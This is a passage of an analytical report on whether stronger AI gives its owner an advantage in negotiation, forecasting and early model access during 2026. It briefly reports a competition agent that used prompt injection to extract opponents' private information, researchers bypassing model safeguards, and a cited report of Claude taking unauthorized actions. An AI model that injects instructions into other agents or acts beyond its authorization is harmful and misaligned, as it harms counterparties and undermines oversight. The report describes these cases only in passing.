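These agents had understood the information. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. But agents gave the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. For instance, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got no higher price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name, before each offer, something they would give and what they wanted in return. Under this rule, informed agents more often failed to reach a deal, and the deals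 they did reach were no more efficient. The final price depended mostly on the first price anyone proposed.

This qualifies the earlier example in which the company used a tool to discover the town's fallback. A fallback is a single number, and the company can offer slightly more. A list of priorities is harder to use, because the agent has to work out a series of trades. But the experiment tested only two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and always had the same model on both sides. Later models may be better at trading concessions.

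A dissenting study, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), went further and found that better models don't negotiate better. Models bargained over the price of a house, with the seller accepting no less than $225,000 and the buyer paying no more than $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. Two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gains from the deal. The models also largely ignored changes in leverage, such as one side having a better alternative or less time. However, all four were small OpenAI models, and each bargained only with a copy of itself, so the study can't show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one.

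When two models negotiate with each other, the result depends on both, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by having thirteen models each bargain over a price 1,800 times with a program they wrote. The frontier models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but some got much more of the surplus than others. A firm that checks only how often its agent closes a deal would miss this difference.

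A party doesn't necessarily need a leading general model to bargain well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a program written for the task in a game where three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and the language models up to 62%. Across all versions, the program captured 74–80%, even though the other players often refused its self-interested offers. However, the program knew exactly how the game worked, an advantage no negotiator has in real life. Each type of player also faced only its own kind, so we don't know which would have won if they had played against each other.

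So far, little evidence from bargaining supports Forethought's worry that the rich could buy better results with more inference compute. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve agents' results. Liang and Xu set GPT-5.2 to low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort made the talks shorter but didn't detectably change the total value or how it was split.

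Some reasoning does seem necessary. The loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment came mostly from the two models without built-in reasoning. One side accepted a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but in only 3% of those by Gemini-2.5-Flash, the weakest of the reasoning models from Google. A party could also use compute in ways these experiments didn't test, such as rehearsing the negotiation thousands of times beforehand.

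### How much depends on the instructions

A weak agent may not be able to match a strong one just by being told to open high and concede slowly. In *Project Deal*, sellers who had asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher than other people's, and Anthropic found no clear benefit after accounting for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The agents were able to follow instructions about style, and one conducted all its business as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

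A competition at MIT in February 2025 tested a much wider range of instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how people from around the world wrote and refined prompts, the written instructions that tell an AI model what to do. Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. Their agents then bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a flat rental and a job offer in more than 180,000 negotiations.

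Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warm agents generally did better than cold ones, although many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win. Aggressive agents sometimes got excellent terms, but they failed to reach a deal more often. The overall winner told its agent to work through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer. This is the kind of planning that Cosentino and colleagues found lacking, although their own template for it didn't help.

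One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It put instructions in its messages to try to make the AIs it was negotiating with reveal their private information. A human negotiator would probably refuse such a request. An AI negotiator therefore needs protection against these attacks as well as bargaining skill, and a party with a security team is more likely to have that protection.

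The strongest evidence that the person instructing an AI agent affects the deal it gets comes from *Agentic Interactions*, in which Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy and sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as many times as they liked. They all had the same facts and the same goal, because each earned a bonus that depended on the surplus their agents won.

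The results still varied a lot. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas titled *Agentic Interactions*, recorded that who wrote the instructions explained 73% of the variation in outcomes. Differences between the prompts explained 63%, and measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17%. These figures overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. Changing the AI model made little difference.

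When people negotiated with each other directly, they most often split the surplus equally. Delegating to AI agents made outcomes, if anything, more unequal. The published summary of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of economic inequality.

*Project Deal* found that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and Imas and colleagues found the opposite. Anthropic acknowledges the tension, and differences between the experiments could explain some of it. *Project Deal* only compared aggressive instructions with all the others, and its instructions came from a short interview. In the car experiment, Imas and colleagues compared complete strategies that people had tested and revised, so the quality of the instructions could vary much more. *Project Deal* also compared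 a company's best model with its smallest. Most recent models may be able to negotiate over a single car with two known fallbacks, whereas finding partners for hundreds of items at once is more demanding.

Instructions can also set how patiently an agent acts, and in Liang and Xu's experiment this affected the split more than the choice of model did. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged about 67% when the buyer was much more patient and about 26% when the seller was. This gap of about 40 points is more than twice the difference between the mixed pairings. But individual negotiations were still hard to predict, because patience and the other features Liang and Xu manipulated together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents split the surplus.

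Firms can change how patient their AI negotiator acts for free, but they need to know whether to make it more or less patient. Liang and Xu compared what agents earned when they acted as patient as their owners really were with what they earned when they acted more or less patient. When delay was moderately costly to the owner, seven of the nine models did best as sellers by exaggerating their patience, but only three did as buyers. Organisations that can run hundreds of practice negotiations will find the right setting for their model and role, while others will have to guess.

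### From small trades to high stakes

When two parties have equally good instructions but one uses a much better model from the same family, that party gets better terms on average, which can come at the other's expense. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the most capable model wins, or that a party can keep improving its terms by paying for more reasoning.

Good instructions matter and cost much less than a frontier model, so a trade union could write one good playbook and share it with all its members. But the experiments separate advantages that often go together in real life. *Project Deal* assigned models at random, and the MIT competition was open to anyone who could write a prompt. A large firm can buy the best model, hire people who are good at instructing it, and test it against the models its suppliers are likely to use. These advantages would add up, even if none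 were decisive alone.

These experiments mostly compare two grades of model that one company offered at the same time, such as Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, or GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A small business that chooses the cheaper grade faces this gap, but early access creates a different one. An incumbent with early access to a new model might be six months ahead of a competitor who uses the best model on the market, and that lead could be smaller or larger than the gap between grades. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* comes closer to measuring it, because it covers 30 or more models with a wide range of capability. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are about a year old now, so their exact figures matter less than the patterns.

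The advantage of having a stronger AI negotiator could be smaller in high-stakes talks. Unlike someone selling a $20 plush toy, a council signing a thirty-year contract would have people read it first, and they might spot a poor deal. People also have longer relationships to protect in important negotiations, which gives even a strong party a reason to hold back.

A stronger AI negotiator could also have a larger advantage in real deals than in Liang and Xu's experiment, where both agents knew the payoff formulas and had fallbacks worth zero. In a real negotiation over a data centre, much of the work is finding out what the deal is worth and looking for alternatives, and a better tool could help with both. Real talks last longer and cover more terms. The stronger side may also have less need to be warm. Jared Curhan, who helped to run the MIT competition, told Walsh that a party with very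 poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it coldly. The aggressive agents in the competition lost deals because their opponents could walk away, which a supplier with only one major customer can't do.

Finally, all the tests of stronger against weaker models had AI agents conduct the whole negotiation. A government negotiating a treaty is more likely to have its diplomats negotiate and ask the AI for advice. The quality of the model then matters only if the diplomats take its advice, and a delegation with good judgement and a mediocre model could do better than one that ignores an excellent model.

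## Does better AI forecasting and analysis give its owner an edge?

A better AI forecast gives its owner an edge only if the other side hasn't already considered the same information and the market price doesn't already reflect it. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, and outsiders can come close for a dollar or two per question. Extra computing power helps up to a point. Exclusive information is harder to match, so it may matter more than model quality in the long run.

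A forecast can help a party in a negotiation judge what a deal is worth. A town about to sign a thirty-year lease, for instance, has to guess what will happen to land prices and whether another buyer will turn up.

### How good the best systems are

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds contests in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he works with Preseen, which makes an AI forecaster.

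Metaculus also compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won this summer by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the best bots, but the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

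ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. The company says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

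The market price is a more useful comparison for anyone who hopes to profit from a forecast. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters it examined on ForecastBench would have done better by copying the market price available to them, and that none demonstrably beat it.

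More recent agents come closer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models that could search for material published before July 2026. On 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, six of the eight did about as well as the market with search, and all eight did worse without it.

### Who owns them, and who can buy them

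Small companies such as Cassi, Preseen and Mantic own several of the leading systems. Google DeepMind, xAI and the hedge fund Bridgewater have also built strong ones, and AI companies can use models they haven't released. Some forecasts are free, such as the political forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which also includes the systems' rationales. Published forecasts help a negotiator only if they cover the right questions, and a council would usually need to ask its own.

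An organization could build a strong AI forecasting system from products that anyone can buy. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, the winner of its spring 2026 tournament, combined commercial models with paid news and search services, according to the bot's maker. The best open-source bot, which anyone can copy, came 11th out of 173. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that hobbyists often reached the top five in earlier tournaments.

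Open-weight models may also be good enough. Wang and colleagues scored agents on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The agent built on GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4, and the one built on the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58.0. But an earlier paper, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), found in May that open-weight models running in standard software did worse than if they had made no predictions. Running them in better software fixed much of this. The two tests used different questions and tools, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly open-weight models are catching up.

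A party with confidential data may want a model it can run itself. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) describes a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics chip and that customers can train for their own field and keep on their own cloud servers. This is the vendor's account of its own product, but it suggests that a firm doesn't need a data centre to use a specialised forecaster privately.

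### What more money buys

Forethought's worry about the rich getting richer applies if forecasting accuracy keeps rising with inference compute. Goel and colleagues tested whether it does by having GPT-5.5 predict 330 events from January to March 2026 in a simulation that released news day by day. Of the five levels of reasoning effort they tried, accuracy rose up to the second-highest but did not improve further at the highest.

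Better methods can partly make up for lower reasoning effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. Low effort made the model's forecasts much worse when it simply searched and reasoned, but did much less harm when it had to break each question into parts and search for evidence on each.

Models are much more accurate when they do more research, at least up to a point. In Goel and colleagues' test, an agent that could keep searching was twice as accurate as one that got the results of a single search. Wang and colleagues found that the models that read the most pages gained the most from search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, read far more and gained 5.8 points.

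How much search helps forecasting depends on the subject. On geopolitics, it helped little on average and sometimes made forecasts worse, plausibly because much of the material it returned was commentary and competing predictions. Diplomats may therefore get less from an expensive research agent than a firm trying to predict a drug approval would.

Averaging several runs of the same system also improves accuracy, but only modestly. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142, a 6.6% improvement for about ten times the computation. *CHAIN* (2026) also found only small gains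 from repeated sampling, but larger ones from a more structured method that used about as many calls to the model.

Combining different models can help people who can't get the best one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) sorted forecasting models into 16 groups and found a pair of weaker models that beat the strongest model in 11 of them. In the other five, a pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. The researchers compared 1,121 pairs, so someone who picks two models at random shouldn't expect the same result. Adding more forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. The ten best bots almost tied with Metaculus's professionals in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points.

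AI forecasting is cheap by the standards of a large negotiation. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the 15 best prize-winning bots spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the lower half of the winners. By spring 2026, Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* found only a weak link between cost and score, which could be due to chance. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that older models cost between 2 and 30 cents for a round of about seven questions. Even at $1.40 per question, a council could ask 1,000 questions for $1,400.

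These figures come mostly from contests among hobbyists and small companies. A hedge fund could spend $10,000 on one important question, but none of these tests covers spending on that scale. At the spending levels they do cover, skill seems to matter more than money. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding, the software that organises a model's research and combines its answers, was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A party that gets access to models nine months late could therefore catch up by building better scaffolding, as long as the party ahead didn't do the same.

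### What a forecast is worth in a bet

Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and one bettor knows that the true chance is 60%. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for choosing a stake, tells the bettor to spend a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of their capital, where p is the probability and q is the price. Here that is 20%. A win multiplies the bettor's capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the average growth rate per bet is

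0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

or about 2%. After 100 such bets, with 60 wins, the bettor would have about 7.5 times as much money as at the start.

The edge shrinks quickly as other people learn the same thing and push up the price.

| Price of the contract | Best stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 20% of capital | 2.0% |
| 55 cents | 11% of capital | 0.5% |
| 60 cents | nothing | 0% |

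When the price moves halfway to the true probability, the bettor's growth rate falls by about three quarters. An overconfident bettor can also lose this advantage. Someone who stakes 20% of their money because they think the chance is 60%, when it is 50%, loses about 2% per bet. To break even at that stake, they need a true chance of just over 55%.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In one example, the market gives three outcomes chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is slightly closer to the truth overall, but someone who used the forecaster's probabilities to bet by the Kelly criterion would lose 28% of their money on average, because they would put 64% of it on an outcome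 that is only 10% likely.

They prove that a different rule makes a profit on average whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the market and the bets hardly move the price. For forecasts judged by squared error, the rule is to bet in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price, selling outcomes that look too expensive. In the example, the bettor would sell the first outcome, which the market has badly overpriced, and make money overall.

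A negotiation over one site may have no market price to correct a mistake. If the company knows something the town doesn't about the land's future value, it keeps that edge until the town finds out or an equally informed buyer makes a bid. Forecasting may therefore be more valuable in private bargaining than on an exchange where thousands of people compete.

### Private gains and public ones

The owner of a forecast can profit even when society gains nothing. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose a state is about to announce a new power line that will raise the value of a town's land from $20 million to $30 million. A company's tool predicts the announcement a month early, and the company buys the land for $21 million. The company gains $9 million that the town would have had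 if it had waited to sell. The power line gets built either way, so the forecast only moves money from the town to the company, and society loses what the research cost.

The forecast would have social value if it changed what people did, for example by letting the company start building a month earlier. Hirshleifer worried that people have a reason to spend too much on learning first what everyone will soon know anyway. He also showed that even public information can do harm if it arrives too soon. For example, two farmers who don't know whose field will flood can agree to share the loss. If they learn this from a forecast before they sign, the farmer with the safe field will refuse.

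But if traders could immediately learn everything from prices, those who paid for research would earn no more than those who didn't. They would stop paying, and prices would no longer reflect what their research found. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that informed traders in a working market must therefore keep enough of an advantage to cover what their information costs. In their model, this is possible because random buying and selling partly hides what the informed traders know.

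Under the model, if AI makes research cheaper, traders might gain less from it. Suppose it costs $1,000 to research a company's shares, and a trader can expect to make $5,000 from the results. More traders will do the research until the expected gain falls to about $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $10, many more will do it, prices will reflect more of what they find, and the expected gain will fall towards $10. But this assumes that everyone can buy the same information. When only one party has access to it, competition doesn't reduce the gain.

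### Measured gains and announced ones

Bridgewater's system is the best-documented forecaster built by an investment firm. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe how several AI agents research a question separately. Another agent looks for points where they disagree and runs further searches to settle them. A statistical correction then moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. The researchers say it is essential to combine several forecasts because individual runs are unstable.

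On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, Bridgewater's system was slightly less accurate than the market price. But combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the system must have found something that traders had missed. An investor needs that kind of information, whether or not the system forecasts better overall. The paper measures accuracy, though, and doesn't show that Bridgewater made more money. Most of the testing was on past events, where information about the outcome can leak into the search results. A live test on 64 markets was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

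Evidence about trading is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes did better than Polymarket, including on the Super Bowl, where the market had about $700 million in trades. It did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. Gu and colleagues point to a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, where every agent lost money even though several forecast better than the market. They also ran their own agent on Kalshi for a month with real money and call the returns very encouraging, but the trial was short and one of the researchers works for Kalshi.

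Governments have published less. Alur and colleagues mention that militaries use forecasting to assess threats and predict conflicts, but that doesn't show whether AI has improved any government's decisions. A ministry that got a better deal because of an AI forecast would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way.

There is better evidence that AI can improve the forecasts of the people it advises. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Most negotiators would use AI more like this assistant than like a bot that trades by itself.

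### Why private data could keep an edge alive

If everyone has the same model and gives it the same news, their forecasts will tend to be similar, and nobody will have much of an edge. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together and showed each one the group's average forecast. The copies moved towards the average, even though the researchers had told them they would be scored on how much better they did than the group, a rule that rewards useful disagreement.

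A party with better information can still get a better answer from the same model. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 predicted 24.8% of outcomes correctly when it received news every day, but only 17.9% when its news stopped at the start of the simulation, with the same reasoning effort in both cases. All this news was public, so the result doesn't directly measure the value of private data. But a negotiator whose opponent knows things that haven't reached the news is in a similar position to the model whose news stopped.

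Large organisations collect much of their private information just by doing business. A retailer with thousands of suppliers knows the price each one accepted last year, while each supplier knows only its own. An AI company knows how well its unreleased models work, which would be useful in talks with a regulator. Cheap analysis makes such records more valuable, because the owner no longer needs a team of analysts to use them. Equal access to models could therefore leave incumbents with a large advantage, or even increase it. Forethought notes that analysis is often most valuable where the most information is hidden.

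Private data doesn't always favour the stronger side. Old records lose value when the market changes, and a supplier knows its own costs better than any retailer does. A town negotiating with a company knows how badly it needs the money and how much noise its residents will put up with. But public bodies often have to publish their budgets and minutes, while companies can usually keep their plans private.

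## Who gets the strongest AI first, and how far behind is everyone else?

AI developers' own staff get the strongest models first, before anyone outside can buy them. Chosen partners and US government testers often come next, followed by paying customers in the countries where the developer sells. In early December 2026, users of the best Chinese open-weight model were about three months behind those customers, and users of the best American one were about six months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the unreleased models are.

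### What keeps people from the best models

Developers train and test a model before they sell it, and their staff can use it in the meantime. Some models never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top product. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions like this one. The uses it listed don't include bargaining, but a developer can also give its lawyers an unreleased model.

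A developer can also give a few outside organisations early or exclusive access to a model. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar consortium called Daybreak, both set up for cybersecurity. The companies' chosen partners have often included large business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

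Price and usage limits restrict how much people can use the models on general sale. When Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July after a suspension, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week. After that they needed usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Such a limit would hardly affect someone who wants advice on one contract, but it matters much more to someone who wants to rehearse the negotiation 500 times.

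Cheaper models are not far behind on general tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) and scored three points lower on an index that combines several tests.

Finally, governments and companies exclude some countries. In June, the US government blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic itself doesn't sell in China, and in September 2025 it extended that policy to majority Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operate.

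National exclusions don't depend on a country's wealth. The June order applied to a rich ally's finance ministry as much as to a poor country's. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the order also conflicted with the administration's aim of exporting American AI, when other countries increasingly want their own AI systems.

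Customers can also get a model that the developer has quietly weakened for certain purposes. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic covertly limited how useful Fable 5 was for AI research, then retreated from the policy within about a day of the launch. A similar limit on negotiation advice would be hard to spot. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

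### How access changed during 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability before long, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Glasswing, to let them find weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

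The general public got its first model of this class about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, neither model was available. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It later found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also worked with the government to train a new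 filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI had agreed to this at the administration's request but said it shouldn't become the normal way to release models. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, also objected, warning that the country was abandoning the strategy it needed to win the AI race (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

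Both restrictions were short. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after OpenAI announced the limits. A delay of two or three weeks would rarely matter in a negotiation that takes months. But nobody could have known in mid-June how long the ban would last, and a foreign firm that had built its negotiating system on Fable 5 would have lost the system at once.

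CNBC then reported in mid-July, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the latest frontier models. Quartz (2026), summarising the story, describes a new programme, Gold Eagle, under which developers would need government approval before bringing partners into a launch. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

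The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that the official position doesn't match what happened. That seems right for June, because the export controls on Anthropic were compulsory and OpenAI had said publicly that the administration was approving its customers. It's less clear that the government kept choosing partners after July, because the claim about Gold Eagle rests on anonymous sources and no list of approved partners is public.

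The written rules could settle who gets the strongest AI first, but the administration has kept them private. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only potential participants would see the details. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access, and that five Democratic senators had complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach".

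The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations had signed a letter asking for its release. The White House had shown it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this secrecy strengthens the biggest companies. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read, and a hospital that wants early access doesn't know whom to ask.

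By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to select partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, but has since released it.

Anthropic imposed the newest restriction itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Customers keep the models they already have, including Claude Fable 5.2, which was the highest-scoring model on public sale in early December.

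Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

A pause on release widens the gap in access between Anthropic's staff and its customers if the staff already have a stronger model. A delay in training narrows it, because nobody has the new model yet. The 14-day wait applies to only one kind of research, so employees could still use a new model for other work during that time.

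### The security case, and its side effect

Anthropic had strong reasons to hold back Mythos Preview. A model that finds a flaw in hospital or power grid software helps whoever uses it first. Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

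The danger Anthropic predicted arrived within five months. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found that it too could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to criticise a competitor's free model, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

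Open release also can't be reversed, because once people have copied a model's parameters, its developer can't take them back or repair the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the risk of misuse from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities therefore persists. It describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. On this view, a longer gap makes everyone safer, including the small towns and suppliers that would otherwise want a shorter one.

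The companies and the government designed their restrictions to stop cyberattacks and other misuse, not to keep users such as a council negotiating a lease from getting good advice. But a developer that withholds a whole model also withholds whatever help the model could give with forecasting and negotiation.

Developers can restrict dangerous uses more narrowly, as they do with Fable 5. Small AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for harmful cybersecurity work. If they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. By design, the classifiers also block many harmless requests, and the version added after the Amazon report interferes more often with routine coding. A council asking about land prices and noise limits should rarely trigger them, so it would usually get help from the same underlying model that Anthropic's partners use.

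Partners may also gain less in negotiations than their early access suggests. Anthropic gave them Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, so a bank that used it to negotiate with suppliers would exceed that purpose. Developers use their own models, so no outside supplier can hold them to such a limit. The bargaining experiments mostly tested older models, so it is unknown how much everyone else loses.

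### Measuring the gap

The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index designed to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model was Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The table shows the leading open-weight models from China and the United States.

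| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights became public on 4 November, and a month later it was three months behind. Estimates made a few weeks apart can therefore differ a lot even if nothing important has changed.

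Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index.

Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete. The length of a task is the time it would take a skilled person. For closed models, the length they can manage half the time doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months multiplies it by

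2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour job, the best open-weight model can handle a job of about seven hours. This gap could matter a lot to someone who wants an agent to run a whole negotiation, but very little to someone who wants a second opinion on an offer.

The gap in cybersecurity looks larger. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index and found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI estimated four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

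Barry's figure is about twice Raschka's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably for several reasons. The gap between models can be smaller in general ability than in a specialised skill. Barry's estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka counted only closed models on public sale, whereas Epoch AI's cyber index has included Mythos Preview, which only partners could use at first. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. A comparison with Mythos Preview measures how far open-weight users are behind a select group, which is closer to what someone negotiating with an incumbent needs to know.

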